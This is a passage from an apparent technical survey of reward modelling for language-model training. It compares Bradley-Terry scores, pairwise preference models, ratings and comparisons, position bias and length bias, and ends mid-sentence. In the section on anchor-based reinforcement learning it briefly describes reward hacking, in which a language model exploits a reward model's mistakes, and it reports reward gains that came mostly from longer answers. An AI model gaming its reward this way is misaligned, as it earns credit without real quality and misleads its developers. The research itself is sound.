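Annotators can produce a circle even if each of them is consistent. One ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Together, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. But a circle at 75% means that some annotators must have circular preferences themselves. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps around the circle, so if every annotator were consistent, the three rates couldn't average more than 67%.

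A model can represent circles without reading responses jointly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes the General Preference Model, which reads each response separately but describes it with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. A fixed formula combines two vectors into the log-odds that the first response wins, and swapping the responses flips the sign. With two numbers per response, each response is an arrow on a plane. If the arrows have equal length, the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. With a proportionality factor of 1.27, three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart give the 75% circle. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this design predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly and clearly beat a BT model. The tests used data containing such preferences, so they don't measure how common circles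 are in ordinary data.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) argues for such richer models because BT scores rule out circles. Dropping scores also changes what reinforcement learning can aim for. No response in the circle is best, since each one usually loses to one of the others. But a language model that writes A, B and C equally often wins half its comparisons against any of them. Against A, for instance, it wins 50% of the time when it writes A, 25% when it writes B and 75% when it writes C. Game theorists call such a mixture a Nash equilibrium.

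One reply is that a score is much simpler to optimise, because reinforcement learning can maximise an average score directly, with no opponent to specify. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns models that judge generated images, lists as practical benefits that developers can discard images below a threshold and train without a reference image. The threshold is the less reliable of the two benefits, because the scores for each prompt have an unknown offset.

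Scores also force the model to be consistent. A PairPM's design doesn't guarantee this, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If people's real preferences are transitive, such a circle is a mistake that the BT formula would have ruled out. Dong and colleagues accept that the BT model may miss some of the complexity of human preferences but consider it a useful approximation.

Circular preferences can't explain the PairPM's advantage on RewardBench. Each prompt has only two responses, so no circle can arise, and a BT model could match every label by scoring the winner higher. Whatever helped the PairPM on Reasoning made the right answer easier to identify.

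### Position bias

Random ordering stops a PairPM from gaining anything by always favouring one slot. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, swapping the responses can still change the result, because the network encodes each word's position in the text.

The usual remedy is to run the model on both orders and average the two probabilities. Suppose a PairPM gives the short answer about leaves 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The average is 0.70, and coming first raised the probability 0.10 above that. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30, the average would be 0.50, so the apparent preference would be due to position alone. After averaging, the probabilities for the two responses always add up to 1, and two identical responses get exactly 0.5. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.71 in the first example, which is almost the same.

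Averaging over both orders takes twice the computation. It also doesn't reduce the format bias that later tests found in RLHFlow's models, because a response keeps its formatting, such as bulleted lists, in either position.

Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, tried to reduce position bias during training as well. Their PairPM answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether one response is better than the other. Every pair appears in both orders in the same batch, and the loss includes a penalty:

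0.1 × (probability in one order − probability in the other order)²

In the leaves example the penalty would be 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004, compared with an ordinary loss of about 0.37 per order. They kept the penalty small to preserve some difference between the positions.

They trained this model and a conventional scalar reward model on 261,760 pairs labelled by people, and measured accuracy in percent.

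| Test set | PairPM, one order | PairPM, other order | PairPM, averaged | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, similar to training data | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| RewardBench | 89.5 | 90.2 | 91.0 | comparable |

Averaging added about a point on the internal set. On unfamiliar prompts it only matched the better order, which is still useful when nobody knows in advance which order that will be. The averaged PairPM beat the scalar model by 3.7 and 3.5 points on the first two sets.

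According to Xu and colleagues, the PairPM is strong partly because it outputs words, as a language model does in pre-training, while a scalar head gives the network an unfamiliar task. Their comparison, like RLHFlow's, therefore doesn't separate the effect of reading both responses at once from the effect of keeping the original output layer. The lack of a clear gain on RewardBench also suggests that the advantage varies with the base model and the data. Srivastava and colleagues later compared the designs across several base models.

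### Choosing among eight candidates

For best-of-N with eight candidates, a BT model needs eight passes, each over the prompt and one response. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, so a PairPM that compares every pair in both orders needs 56 passes, each over the prompt and two responses. Zhao and colleagues used a knockout tournament, which needs seven matches. The table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens and responses of 400 tokens.

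| Method | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| BT model | 8 | 4,000 |
| PairPM, knockout, one order per match | 7 | 6,300 |
| PairPM, knockout, both orders | 14 | 12,600 |
| PairPM, every pair in both orders | 56 | 50,400 |

A knockout needs few comparisons because it never rechecks a result. Suppose the PairPM prefers the best of the eight candidates to any other 90% of the time, independently in each match. The best candidate must win three matches to win the knockout, which happens with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

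Jiang and colleagues described the method that Srivastava and colleagues later used, in which each winner is compared with the next candidate in a shuffled order. It also takes seven comparisons, but the number of wins the best candidate needs depends on its place in the order. If it comes first, it has a 48% chance of winning the seven comparisons it needs. If it comes last, it needs only one win. Its average chance over all shuffles is 65%, so the knockout is more reliable with the same number of comparisons. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues got the best results by comparing every pair of candidates.

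Dong and colleagues did not use their PairPM to rank responses in their own training runs, despite its higher accuracy, partly because it required more computation. They also wanted to counteract length bias, and found it easier to subtract a penalty from a score than to adjust a set of comparisons. They judged the BT model good enough for their purposes on tasks other than reasoning.

### Getting a score back from comparisons

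Developers who prefer a PairPM but need one number per response can calculate it from the model's outputs. The simplest choice is the response's mean probability of beating the others. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and C with 0.9, and B beats C with 0.7, the means are 0.85 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.20 for C. Each mean depends on which other responses are in the set. Adding a poor response D that loses to each of the others with probability 0.95 raises C's mean from 0.20 to 0.45.

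Comparing every response with one fixed reference avoids this. The log-odds of winning then serve as the score:

score = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of beating the reference

An averaged probability of 0.70 becomes a log-odds of 0.85. If the BT assumption holds, this number is exactly the response's BT score minus the reference's. But the result is unreliable when the reference is much worse than the candidates, as in Xu and Kankanhalli's example with a bad response.

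If the BT assumption fails, the ranking depends on which response is the reference. In the 75% circle, with A as the reference, C gets a score of 1.10 and B gets −1.10, even though B usually beats C.

Jiang and colleagues used neither method by default. They added up a candidate's confidence values against all the others, in both orders, which also cancels any constant bonus for a position. For N candidates whose confidence values follow the BT formula, the sum in one order is

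N × (candidate's score) − (sum of all scores)

This gives the same ranking as the candidates' BT scores. In the circle, all three candidates get zero, which is the same result as the best BT fit.

Another option is to fit a BT model to the PairPM's judgments, which works even when some pairs haven't been compared. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for AI agents that attempt software-engineering tasks. For eight attempts at one task, it schedules five rounds of four comparisons, so it makes 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair. The schedule follows the style of a Swiss chess tournament, where players usually meet opponents with similar records. The fit gives each attempt a score, and a penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. The scores are comparable only within a task, which is enough for the training procedure.

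### Reinforcement learning against an anchor

Xu and colleagues trained a language model using the PairPM's probabilities directly as the reward, without a BT reward model. Before training, they chose one answer to each prompt as the anchor. The anchor is the best of several answers from the starting model, although they call it the "ground truth". During training, the language model writes a new answer and the PairPM compares it with the anchor in both orders. The reward is the average probability that the new answer wins.

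Their main argument is that BT scores are not comparable across prompts. A 70% chance of beating the anchor is easier to interpret, if the anchors are about equally good.

The probability also flattens near 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. The language model therefore gains little from raising the log-odds further on prompts where it already beats the anchor. Xu and colleagues expect this to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model earns more reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

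They compared the method with ordinary PPO on an in-house model with 70 billion parameters. On their internal tests, the overall score rose from 50.9 to 52.3, with the largest gain, 3 points, in general language tasks. Results on public benchmarks were similar.

| Benchmark | What it tests | PPO | Pairwise PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | university subjects | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 88.3 | 88.4 |
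| KOR-Bench | reasoning with unfamiliar rules | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| BBH | varied hard reasoning tasks | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 52.1 | 55.1 |

The average gain is about one point, and programming got worse. Without repeated runs or error bars, the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real effect. The gains on KOR-Bench, GPQA and IFEval are larger. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement in following instructions to more accurate judgments, and the improvement in reasoning to less reward hacking.

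The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the PairPM from the effect of the anchor. A scalar reward model can also use an anchor, by subtracting the anchor's score from the new answer's score and applying the sigmoid. Xu and colleagues include this version in their derivation but report no results for it. Its reward would also flatten near 1, and the subtraction would cancel the unknown offset for each prompt. These two effects could account for some or all of the gain.

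PPO also needs a value model, a second network that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. The anchor complicates this estimate because the reward depends on it, but the language model never sees it. In smaller experiments, Xu and colleagues tried either showing the anchor to the value model or training the value model with a scalar reward model that they had taught to imitate the PairPM. Showing it the anchor worked better in five of six categories, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8).

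They blame the scalar model's imitation of the PairPM. The PairPM reads both answers together, but the scalar model has to reproduce its judgment by reading each answer separately. The formula they print may also be at fault, since it trains the score gap to equal the win probability. Two identical answers have a score gap of 0 and a win probability of 0.5, so no scalar model could satisfy the formula exactly. Training the score gap to equal the log-odds of winning would have avoided this conflict.

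The choice of anchor also affected the results. With one random answer per prompt as the anchor, the small model's overall result was 39.2. It rose to 40.7 with the best of 5 answers and 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. A scalar reward model chose these anchors, so the method still depended partly on single scores, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the highest scores among 40 or 50 candidates were unreliable. Even the worst of 5 was a better anchor than a random answer, at 40.1. They attribute this to random answers varying more in quality from prompt to prompt, which makes the same win probability mean different things.

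This method takes two passes per answer, however many answers the language model writes per prompt. The number of passes grows much faster if the answers are compared with each other. *IRPM* gives that extra computation as its reason for training a model that judges single responses. The model is for use with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. For a group of 16, comparing all the answers with each other in both orders takes 240 passes, comparing each answer with an anchor takes 32, and judging each answer on its own takes 16.

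## Comparisons against ratings: the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

In pointwise training, the reward model learns to reproduce the ratings that annotators give to single responses. If they give the short answer about yellow leaves a 4 and the model outputs 3.2, the loss is the squared error:

loss = (score − rating)² = (3.2 − 4)² = 0.64

The gradient of the squared error is twice the error, so it keeps growing as the prediction gets worse, whereas the gradient of the ordinary Bradley-Terry (BT) loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude. When annotators disagree, the score with the lowest total squared error is the average of their ratings. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 1 give a target of 3, which no annotator chose.

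A rating places a response on an absolute scale, so a developer can keep every response rated "mostly helpful" or better and discard the rest, even when the responses answer different prompts. Annotators can also rate attributes separately, which can show, for instance, that a response is accurate but too long.

The drawback of ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose a lenient annotator would give the short answer a 5 and the long one a 4, while a strict annotator would give them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer the short answer. But if the strict annotator rates only the short answer and the lenient one rates only the long answer, the short answer gets a 3 and the long one a 4, and the model learns the wrong order. A coarse scale also hides small differences, because two responses that both deserve roughly a 3 get the same label.

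### Two kinds of label for the same responses

Most public datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so when researchers test one against the other, the prompts and annotators usually differ too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both kinds of label for HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each.

Annotators saw the prompt and both responses. They first rated each response on a five-level scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, although they could mark both responses as invalid. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

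The guidelines put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were told to prefer the better-formatted response when the prompt specified no format, and the shorter response when two tied on everything else. A model trained on these labels should therefore learn some preference for formatting.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar comparisons and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three annotators disagreed widely, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of this increase was inevitable because the filter removed the disagreements.

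The preferences mostly agreed with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the five-level scale was too coarse to capture some differences that people could see. The correlation might have been lower if separate groups had done the rating and the comparing, because these annotators compared the responses right after rating them.

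### Training on the strength of a preference

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One regression model predicted all five ratings and another predicted only helpfulness. For the comparisons, Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the BT loss. Here d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better):

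ordinary: −log σ(d)

margin: −log σ(d − m)

scaled: −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss trains the model to give a larger score gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times in the data. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart.

| Score gap d | Strength m | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
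| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |

With the margin loss, a strong preference that the model already ranks correctly by one point produces the same size of gradient, 0.88, as a slight preference that it misranks by one point. The scaled loss produces the largest gradients for strong preferences that the model misranks. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the least weight in the scaled loss.

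The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent. The last row is a pairwise preference model (PairPM) trained on the same comparisons.

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| BT, ordinary | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
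| BT, margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| BT, scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled BT | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |
| The same, extrapolated | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| PairPM | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

The best regression model and the best BT model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded, including how strong each preference was.

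Using both kinds of label worked better than using either alone. Training the helpfulness model further with the scaled BT loss raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%. ExPO, which moves the weights further in the direction this second stage had moved them, raised it to 94.1%. Training with BT first and regression second reached only 92.2%, probably because BT scores ranged from about −35 to 5 while the ratings ranged from 0 to 4, so the regression stage began with very large errors.

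The combined model's score of 94.1% put it first among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. That record no longer stands, and the benchmark itself is somewhat dated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a separate average that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination.

Even in 2024, the ranking needed interpretation. The best outside model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8% overall and 91.4% on Chat-Hard, where Wang and colleagues' model scored 85.7%. Skywork led by 11 to 19 points on the parts of Chat-Hard where GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers, but by only 1 to 2 points where people had. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's training data contained GPT-4 judgments, so the model had learned to predict GPT-4.

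### What the matched design leaves open

Because the prompts, responses, annotators and base model were the same, none of them can explain a difference between regression and BT. The amount of training data was not quite the same, because the regression models were trained for two passes over the HelpSteer2 ratings and the BT models for one pass over the 6,766 pairs left after filtering.

The selection procedure also makes small differences hard to trust. For each setting, Wang and colleagues tested several checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the best one. They also searched for a good ExPO factor and chose 1.52, so some of the 0.4 points that ExPO added may come from that search.

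A more basic limit is that the annotators saw both responses while rating. A strict annotator was strict with both, so differences in strictness between annotators hardly matter. The experiment compares ratings and preferences from the same sitting, and doesn't measure how ratings perform when each annotator sees only one response. Such ratings are cheaper to collect and probably noisier.

In RLHFlow's experiment, the PairPM beat the BT model on Reasoning by 8 points, but here it trails the ordinary BT model by 7. Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing between two responses is harder than scoring one, since the model has to evaluate both and then compare them. They also warn that their dataset is small and general in content, and that other data could lead to a different conclusion. These conflicting results don't show that either design is better at reasoning.

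RewardBench also can't show whether the combined model rewards length. When Wang and colleagues used the model for reinforcement learning with the REINFORCE algorithm, the average response grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, even though the guidelines told annotators to break ties in favour of the shorter answer. They consider the extra text meaningful because the trained model also did well on AlpacaEval 2 after an adjustment for length. This is some evidence, although AlpacaEval 2 used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead of people.

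### Turning ratings into pairs

Developers can turn ratings into preference pairs by keeping only which response scored higher. The best-known dataset used this way is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 63,967 prompts and four responses to each, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

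The pool included large and small models from the same family. Such models write in a similar style but differ in quality, so Cui and colleagues hoped that no style would become a reliable sign of a good answer.

To get one number per response, they averaged the four ratings. Here is how that could go for the leaves question, with invented ratings:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
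|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Long, with the false claim about frost | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 |

The preference pair records only that the long answer won. It omits that the lead was a quarter of a point, that both answers were good, and that the winner was less truthful. A pair with averages of 5 and 1 would get the same label. Averaging the ratings also involves a value judgment, since it lets two extra points for helpfulness cancel two lost points for truthfulness. A developer could keep the size of the lead by using it as the strength m in a scaled loss, but the separate attribute ratings would still be lost.

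The four responses to each prompt make six pairs, or 383,802 across the dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, and the missing 11% are probably ties. Wang and colleagues describe a later conversion that keeps one pair per prompt, matching the response with the highest average rating against one of the other three at random. This discards the ratings of the other two responses. It also makes the difficulty of the pairs vary by chance, because the lower-rated response may be nearly as good as the higher-rated one or far worse.

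The way GPT-4 produced the ratings also affected the reward model's accuracy. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged attribute ratings and another on a single overall rating per response, adding the same public datasets to each. The first model averaged 71.0% accuracy over four test sets, against 69.9% for the second. The gap was largest on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, at 65.2% against 62.0%. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 rates more carefully when it scores attributes separately. Another is that GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it rated the attributes, but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating. If the second explanation is right, the UltraFeedback ratings work well partly because they are already comparisons, and the same may be true of the HelpSteer2 ratings.

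Wang and colleagues tested conversion by training their helpfulness model further with the scaled BT loss, using pairs made from the HelpSteer2 ratings instead of real comparisons. The model scored 92.9%, no better than before, while training on real comparisons raised its score to 93.7%. This isn't surprising, because the model had already learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no reward model, is a fairer test. With real comparisons, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.1% to 40.4%. With converted ratings it fell to 32.6%, and the responses were about 100 characters longer than with real comparisons. Part of this difference could come from the strict filtering of the comparisons, which raised reward-model accuracy by about a point.

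### Learning a scale from comparisons

Two papers from 2026 attempt the opposite conversion. They want a model that rates single responses, but they train it mainly on comparisons.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2026) train a generative judge, a language model that writes out its evaluation before giving a score. The judge reads one response, adds its own criteria to a fixed list for that kind of task, assesses the response against the full list and gives it a score from 0 to 10.

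For each preference pair, the judge scores the winner and the loser in several evaluations each, without target scores from annotators. An evaluation of the winner is rewarded if its score is above the loser's average, and an evaluation of the loser is rewarded if its score is below the winner's average. Suppose the winner's scores average 7.1 and the loser's 5.2. Scores of 8.2 for the winner and 4 for the loser are rewarded, while scores of 4.3 for the winner and 7.2 for the loser are not. The reward is 1.2 if the score differs from the other response's average by up to 2 points, and 1.4 if it differs by more. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded evaluations more likely.

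Jian and colleagues also trained BT models on the same data, starting from the same Qwen3 models. The table gives accuracy in percent. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompting only | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| BT, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
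| Qwen3-14B, prompting only | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| BT, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The BT models do better than the others on RewardBench but far worse on RM-Bench. On the hard pairs they do worse than the same language model with no preference training, so the training seems to have taught them to reward style.

PaTaRM and a BT model both score one response at a time, so pointwise scoring probably doesn't explain PaTaRM's lead. The more obvious difference is that PaTaRM reasons in writing first, and it had a preliminary round of training on evaluations written by a much larger model. When Jian and colleagues gave PaTaRM both responses at once and asked it to choose, with no further training, its accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on both benchmarks.

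When the reward models were used to choose the best of eight responses, PaTaRM's advantage over the BT model depended on which model generated them. With responses from the small Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM-8B's choices won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 14.7% for the BT model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. With responses from GPT-4o-mini, PaTaRM's and the BT model's choices both won about 59.9%.

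PaTaRM's scale is also less absolute than it looks. The reward depends only on how the two responses' scores compare, so it doesn't fix the meaning of any particular score. During the 8B model's training, the average score of winning responses fell from 7.8 to 6.7, and that of losing responses fell from 4.5 to 2.0. Jian and colleagues present this as reassuring, because the gap didn't grow through rising scores. But if a developer set a cutoff of 7, a response with the average winning score would pass at the start of training and fail at the end.

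*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tackles the meaning of the scale more directly. Its model reads one response and spreads its probability over the numbers 1 to 9, using the language model's own next-word probabilities for those digits. The predicted preference is the chance that a number drawn for the winner is higher than one drawn for the loser. For example, suppose the winner has a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of an 8, and the loser has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 7. An 8 always wins and a 6 wins 60% of the time, so

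P(winner preferred) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

Training raises this probability. At test time, the score is the average of the distribution, here 7.0 and 5.8. If the numbers come from a continuous Gumbel distribution with fixed spread, the formula becomes the BT formula. A discrete scale allows ties, but the training formula counts them as failures, so it still pushes apart the scores of two equally good responses.

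Training on comparisons alone again leaves the scores loosely defined. The paper therefore also labels each response in the training pairs as good, normal or bad, and training shifts the probability of its score towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

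Ranking accuracy for the same model rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the coarse ratings, which came mostly from an AI system. In a separate test on role-playing conversations, the model without these ratings scored 64.3 overall, and a BT model with a margin scored 64.2. Adding the ratings raised the first model's score to 65.4, so almost all of its gain over the BT model came from the extra labels rather than the new formula.

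### Are AI judges easier to distract when they compare?

When an AI judge supplies the labels, developers must decide whether it should rate responses or compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how much superficial features sway the judge under each protocol. They prompted four open models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more, and did not train any reward models.

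They first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. Another language model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any errors. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response. The judges compared every pair in both orders and also rated single responses from 1 to 7.

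| Change to the losing response | Flips when comparing | Flips when rating |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. In a second test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt and differed only in such a feature. The judges rated them equally in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties.

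A rating scale that produces so many ties may be insensitive, and the HelpSteer2 annotations show that equal ratings can hide real differences. Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this concern by making some responses break one, two or three of the instructions. Both comparisons and ratings usually identified the response that followed them all. When the faulty response also sounded assertive, accuracy dropped sharply for comparisons and stayed about the same for ratings. So the ratings were sensitive enough to catch broken instructions, though these are fairly conspicuous errors.

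The flip rates are harder to interpret. The experiment has no neutral rewrite as a control, and any rewording might flip some close comparisons. A rewrite might also make a response genuinely clearer. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and Tripathi and colleagues leave testing judges that do reason first for later work.

The result doesn't carry over directly to reward models. A BT model scores each response separately, so it can learn a judge's preference for assertiveness only from the labels. A PairPM takes both responses as input, but its training can make it more or less sensitive to style than a prompted judge. PaTaRM provides a counterexample. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, its 14B model was right 73.0% of the time when it scored responses separately and 76.4% when it compared them.

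## Measuring and removing length bias: FiMi-RM

Suppose a dataset has 100 preference pairs, and the better response is also the longer one in 70 of them. The annotators pay no attention to length and pick the better response 80% of the time. The longer response then wins 56 of the 70 pairs in which it is better and 6 of the other 30, or 62% overall. Someone who saw only that 62% might wrongly conclude that the annotators prefer longer responses.

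A reward model trained on these labels can still learn a length bias. If the network's estimate of quality identifies the better response only 60% of the time, it matches 56% of the labels, while length alone matches 62%. Length identifies the better response 70% of the time, so when the two clues disagree (and their errors are independent), the network predicts the labels best by following length until its estimate of quality is right more than 70% of the time. The same data can therefore produce a strong length bias in a weak reward model and hardly any in a good one.

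### Three measures

The simplest measure of length bias splits the held-out pairs by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter, and reports accuracy on each group. A model that always prefers the longer response gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A model without length bias can still have unequal accuracies. In the example, a perfect judge of quality agrees with 56 of the 62 labels where the longer response won (90%) and 24 of the 38 where the shorter one won (63%), a gap of 27 points. Comparing two models' gaps on the same data is therefore safer than interpreting a single gap.

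Another measure is the correlation between score and length. The result can depend heavily on whether researchers calculate it within each prompt or over all responses together. Suppose a factual question gets answers of 50 and 100 words, with scores of 3 and 2, and an essay prompt gets answers of 400 and 500 words, with scores of 6 and 5. Longer responses tend to score higher over all four, but the longer answer to each prompt scores lower, and only comparisons within a prompt affect which answer wins.

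The reason is the unknown offset that a Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model adds to its scores for each prompt. If

score = quality + f(length) + c(prompt)

then subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes c(prompt). A correlation within a prompt removes it too, because it uses only differences from that prompt's average. The quality difference remains, however, so even this correlation isn't a pure measure of bias.

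Regression tries to separate the two. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that appear in several experiments above come from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each chatbot's answer with one from a fixed baseline, itself a version of GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

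P(chatbot preferred) = σ(chatbot term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The chatbot term measures the chatbot's overall quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so another 100 words count for less when the answer is already much longer than the baseline's. After fitting the formula, they set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if the chatbot term is −0.4 and its long answers add 0.6, the judge prefers the chatbot 55% of the time, but the adjusted win rate is 40%.

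The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. When the baseline model was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 chatbots, although the bootstrap p-value for that increase was 0.07.

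Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers, much like the accuracy split. The average reached a correlation of only 0.95 and was easy to game. Cutting GPT-4's worst answers down to a few characters raised its win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points under the regression. They had to add a penalty on φ to keep the regression's increase that low, because otherwise the regression attributes the truncated answers' poor quality to their length.

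How well a regression measures length bias depends on how well its proxy tracks quality. In the 100-pair example, a regression on length alone gives the longer response a bonus of ln(62/38), about 0.49. If the regression also includes which response is better, the bonus is exactly zero. Real data doesn't include that second variable, and the chatbot term is a rough substitute for it.

All three measures work for both designs, but they are easier to apply to a BT model than to a pairwise preference model (PairPM).

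| Measure | What a BT model must supply | What a PairPM must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by which response is longer | a score for each response | the win probability, averaged over both orders |
| Correlation within a prompt | scores for several responses to the prompt | each response's average win probability against the others |
| Regression on length difference | the score gap for each pair | the log-odds of winning for each pair |

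The correlation is the expensive one for a PairPM, which has to compare every pair of responses.

### How much of the gain was length

Reward-model developers had noticed responses getting longer since at least Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning was due to length. They trained BT reward models from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three datasets, then ran PPO against each reward model.

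| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response wins | Reward model accuracy | Correlation within a prompt | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | people | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | prompts asking for good or bad answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 27% |

They calculated the correlation over sets of eight responses to the same prompt. For the last column, they grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and checked how much the average score rose within each range after PPO. On WebGPT, it hardly rose. Nearly all of the gain came from answers getting longer, from 100 tokens to 230.

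WebGPT favors long responses the least but has the strongest correlation. It is also the dataset whose labels the reward model predicted worst, which fits the example at the start of this section. Three datasets can't establish the pattern, but Singhal and colleagues found something similar inside each dataset. The reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where they were confident, they usually preferred the longer response, including on the pairs they got wrong.

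Singhal and colleagues then threw away the reward model and ran PPO with a reward based only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

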